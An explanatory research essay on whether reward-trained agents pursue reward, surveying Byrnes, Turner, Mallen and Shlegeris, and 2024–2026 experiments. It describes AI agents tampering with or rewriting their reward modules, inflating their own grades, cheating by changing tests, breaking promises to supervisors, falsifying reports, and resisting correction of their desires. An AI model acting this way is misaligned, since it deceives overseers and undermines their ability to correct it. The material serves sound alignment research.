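Suppose people rate the events at 0.4 before an action, and at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 over the next three steps. The differences from the first rating are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. The action fails the first test, and it fails the second because the differences add up to 0.1. It passes the third, since 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.2. An action can therefore pass the third test despite a brief rise in approval if people later become harder to please.

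The tests can't distinguish manipulation from people changing their minds for good reasons. If people distrust a new treatment until they see it work, they will later rate the same events higher, and the action that introduced the treatment may get a value of 0.

The penalty also applies only to past actions, so it prevents future manipulation only if the agent's model generalises correctly from the cases it has seen. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model will do so, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

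## When training on rewards shapes the utility function

In the designs so far, someone decides how the agent's utility function depends on its reward module. Most trained systems have no code that specifies this. The module scores what the agent does during training, a learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the agent, and what the agent pursues results from those adjustments. It may pursue reward, things that usually came with reward, or something its designer didn't expect.

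### How a reward changes the agent

In policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and the older REINFORCE, the agent is a neural network with adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. The network takes in the history h and puts out a probability π_θ(a | h) for each action a. After the agent acts and the module returns a reward r, the algorithm changes the parameters. In its simplest form, the rule is:

```
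θ  ←  θ + α · (r − b) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | h)
```

Here b is roughly the average reward the agent has been getting, α is a small step size, and the last term is the change in θ that makes the action more probable. A reward above average makes the action more likely in similar situations, and one below average makes it less likely. The reward appears only in this update. The network doesn't calculate an expected reward when it picks an action, unless training happens to have produced parameters that make it do so.

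Other methods learn an estimate W(h) of the future reward after each history. With h′ for the history one step later, the rule is:

```
δ     =  r + γ·W(h′) − W(h)
W(h)  ←  W(h) + α·δ
```

The prediction error δ is positive when things go better than the estimate implied. An agent that plans with such an estimate scores possible futures using its current estimate, which therefore serves as u_t. The reward module can correct the estimate only afterwards, and only on histories that actually happen.

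*Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, points out that people choose actions and learn from feedback at the same time, while a system whose parameters are fixed after training only chooses actions. Rewards therefore stop changing u_t in such a system, and it may no longer have a reward module.

### A planner and a routine that edits its desires

Steve Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes an agent with two parts. A planner has a learned model of the world and a set of desires, by which Byrnes means whatever makes it choose one option over another. A separate routine compares the reward received with how much the planner desired the outcome, and edits the desires to shrink the difference. The routine doesn't understand the world, so it follows a rule of thumb, such as raising the desirability of whatever the planner was representing at that moment.

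The two parts together form a system that maximises reward, but the planner by itself pursues its present desires. It cannot query the module, so it has to learn what the module rewards from the rewards it receives.

The work example shows how much these rewards leave open. Suppose the planner predicts two features of each step, whether a task gets done and whether the module returns 1, and scores the step as

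```
score = w_task · (task done) + w_signal · (module returns 1)
```

After each step, the routine adds α·(r − score) to the weight of every feature that was present. As long as the original module is in place, the two features always occur together, so any two weights that add up to 1 predict the rewards perfectly. But they give different values to rewriting the module, if the planner assumes its weights will stay as they are:

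| w_task, w_signal | Honest work | Rewrite and idle | Rewrite and keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 0, 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

With equal weights, the planner rewrites the module and goes on working. Byrnes would call this a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward, other things being equal. An agent with a strong drive cares only about reward. He suspects almost all people have the weak drive and almost none have the strong one, though he isn't sure that feelings of pleasure correspond to the brain's reward signal.

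Byrnes lists some factors that affect an agent's final weights. If credit goes mainly to things that happen just before the reward, the reward signal itself comes slightly too late to get much of it. The order of learning also matters. If the planner at first represents only tasks, w_task climbs to 1. When it later discovers the module, its predictions are already right, so the routine has nothing to correct and w_signal stays at 0, an effect psychologists call blocking. If the planner represents both features from the start, with weights of 0, both end up at 0.5. Byrnes also suspects a bias towards simple functions of sensory input, but says he is still confused about how that works.

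In his example of an addictive drug, a person can know exactly how the drug acts on the brain and still not want it, because she judges the plan by the desires she has before taking it. Once she tries it, the unexpectedly large reward changes her desires, and she wants to take it again. Until then she resembles an observation-utility agent, except that experience can change her rule for judging futures.

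In the work example, suppose the weights are 1 and 0, and a fault makes the module return 1 on a step when the agent idles. With α = 0.1, w_signal rises to 0.1. Honest work now scores 6.6, but rewriting the module and continuing to work scores 7, so a single fault is enough to change the agent's plan.

A commenter objected that this makes the agent's aim very delicate. A dull agent would enjoy a video of its reward button being pressed, a cleverer one would want someone to press the real button, and a still cleverer one would notice the wire from the button to its reward circuit. Byrnes replied that an agent which keeps learning gets no reward from the video and loses interest in it. An agent that values the real button has no false belief to correct, and shorting the wire would destroy the thing it values. This explains why such an agent could be stable, but not how a designer could make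 sure that training produces an agent that values the button, and Byrnes does not claim to have a plan for that.

A planner that understands the routine may also want to stop it. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brain made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if it gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects the planner to sabotage the routine unless it comes to endorse the edits. A realistic agent resists correction for the same reason.

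### Turner's argument

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward. The argument has four steps:

1. Reward makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations.
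2. Early in training, those decisions are about the task. A robot that gets a reward for putting trash in a bin is recognising trash and picking it up, so training strengthens these abilities and not thoughts about reward.
3. The agent therefore comes to pursue things that went along with reward, such as trash in the bin, before it understands where its reward comes from.
4. Once it does understand, it judges the plan of pressing its own reward button by what it already pursues. Pressing the button puts no trash away, and would train the agent to press it again instead of cleaning. So it leaves the button alone.

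In step 4, the agent makes the same calculation as the realistic agent, but with a utility function that was shaped by training rather than written by a designer. To do this, the agent must foresee how reward would change it.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Turner asks why anyone would expect an agent to think about reward early on, when nobody expects a robot trained in a blue room to end up pursuing blue walls. The comparison is weaker for an agent trained on many kinds of task, because reward follows success in all of them but the walls are blue in only one room. Turner partly grants this. If an agent learns to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its thinking about reward, while only its own task reinforces each skill.

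He also answers the objection that some learning algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximises reward, however remote the reward is. If this applied to people, he says, the algorithm could make someone cross the world to take cocaine. But the proofs require the agent to explore everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself.

Another objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. This shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that want it, but not that the same will happen in neural networks. Selection also can't favour seeking reward over seeking anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object,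 training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red objects.

Turner also concludes that reward is not a kind of utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes, while reward is an instruction for adjusting the agent. For example, designers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning (reward shaping), without caring about those steps for their own sake.

### Why a capable learner might aim at reward

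Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, also start from what training strengthens. In their model, a pattern of computation inside the agent gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. A reward-seeking pattern favours whatever actions it predicts will bring reward. If reward alone determines what training strengthens, no other pattern can gain more influence.

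They give the example of a coding agent whose reward depends on a reward model's score and on test cases, some of which are wrong. If 2 of 100 tests are wrong, an agent that aims at correct programs passes 98, while a competent agent that aims at reward passes all 100. Reward-seeking has a further advantage on new kinds of task. The agent has no suitable habits for these tasks yet, but it can do well immediately if it can work out what will earn reward, and training strengthens this general ability each time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward is a simple goal and that pursuing it takes no unnecessary instrumental reasoning.

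The model doesn't single out reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe other motives that fit the training equally well:

- An agent may want something in the distant future and seek reward now so that training leaves it with influence later.
- It may have a patchwork of narrow motives that together earn the maximum reward in every situation it meets in training.

Training also doesn't always find the best-fitting motive. Many current models probably finish training without trying some cheats that would have earned more reward, so the motives they started with still matter. If developers also test models and reject those that behave badly, strict reward-seekers are no longer the best fit.

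The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Turner expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary desire for reward, as some people do. He accepts that an agent which hits the reward button early in training may learn to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of the agent's reach until the agent can foresee the effect of pressing it. In a 2023 note he limited the argument to model-free policy gradients, and in 2022 he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. He has since acknowledged that such a model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, which weakens step 2. He still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a language model into a reward optimizer.

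However, Mallen concedes in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that the model leaves out how reflection might change an agent's motives. Step 4 of Turner's argument depends on such reflection. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that advanced agents will take control of their reward, but this doesn't settle the matter because their argument assumes an agent that already plans for reward.

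### Part of the agent, or a description of it?

The desires of Byrnes's agent are learned estimates of reward and value, stored in identifiable places in the computer's memory even if nobody can interpret them. But Byrnes doesn't expect them to be consistent. The planner may find the same course of action attractive or unattractive depending on how it represents it, so there may be no single function of histories that reproduces its choices.

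A policy network may have no component of this sort. Its policy, like every policy, is optimal for some utility function, but a function built to match the policy adds nothing to a record of the network's behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris treat a motivation as a model of the agent's inputs and outputs, without claiming that any internal mechanism corresponds to it. Such a model is useful if it is short and correctly predicts what the agent does in new situations. The three pairs of weights in the table describe an agent equally well if it has never been able to rewrite its module, and what it does when it first has the opportunity could show which pair describes it best.

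One can also study what causes a model's behaviour without identifying a complete utility function. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that steering its model Claude Fable 5 against the network's internal representation of graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the representation affects the model's actions, but it doesn't show that the model ranks outcomes by reward.

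### Small agents with a shortcut

Two experiments from 2026 gave small trained agents an action that interferes with their reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, all 80 agents with a tampering action learned to use it. In one group, 1 agent in 20 still solved its task, and in another group none did, compared with 20 in 20 in both cases when tampering was not available. In the cases the experimenters calculated, the best policy was to tamper once or twice and reach the goal within 13 steps. The trained agents tampered far more often, with group medians from about 39 to 173 times per episode.

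*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested a reward found by automated search. Adding a free reset action reduced successful runs from 20 in 20 to 4 in 20. A score for learning fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents trained on the task reward alone, though that comparison used different random seeds.

These agents could stumble on the shortcut during training, and learning then strengthened their tendency to take it, as with the drug after the first dose. The results confirm that accidental contact with a shortcut can be enough to start this process. They are poor evidence that the agents plan for reward, since the agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* tampered so much that they missed the larger reward for finishing the task.

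The language models that graded their own answers show a milder pattern. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, and Mistral-7B inflated its arithmetic grades but still answered about 75 per cent of the questions correctly. This resembles the planner with equal weights, which rewrites its module and keeps working. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up.

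### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Early work on language models looked for direct tampering with rewards. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, and that such an artificial series of tasks may not arise naturally.

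Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the broader question of whether a model pursues its grader's approval or what its developers intend. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the experimenters changed the models' beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave.

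The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they use a given style f, on a log-odds scale:

```
gap = logit(rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't)
    − logit(rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)
```

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. These preferences must be opposed because a model that learns only what the grader wants may infer that users want the same thing. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

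To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which target each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training, and the model already favoured the grader before that training.

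They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed little. The gap clearly grew in two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed in the other two.

In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't complete its task without it. The documents describe either a grader that rewards completing tasks and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

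| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern.

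The method also distinguished the original models from versions that Redwood Research had trained separately on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by changing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention the cheats, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than those particular cheats.

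These results are evidence against Turner's view if it is read as saying that trained models are indifferent to how they are scored. But the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the experimenters did not look for.

### Reward and the things that come with it

The experiment with documents separates the grader's wishes from those of users and developers, but it doesn't separate the grader's approval from the number the reward module outputs, because the documents always describe the two as going together. A model would follow the grader whether it wanted approval, the number or just to pass whatever test it faced. Turner made a similar distinction in a forum comment on other experiments of this kind, saying that the model aims at things like passing the tests and not at reward in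 his sense. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal.

These explanations predict different behaviour in a suitable test. Mallen and Shlegeris describe credibly offering an agent high reward for behaviour that developers would later train away. An agent that wants reward accepts the offer, while one that wants lasting influence declines it. To test whether an agent wants the reward number or approval, an experimenter could let it choose between failing a test with high reward and passing it with none, which is close to Turner's original definition.

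Such tests have two practical difficulties. The first concerns the reward itself. If the experimenter gives the reward and lets the model learn from it, the test may create the desire it was supposed to detect, just as trying the drug creates a desire for it. If the parameters stay fixed, the model has to believe in the reward even though it will never change the model. The second difficulty is that a capable model may recognise the test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, gpt-5.5 took a stated conflict between the grader and users to be a test and submitted the code users wanted. Its choice might reflect a preference for users or a belief that the real grader would reward siding with them.
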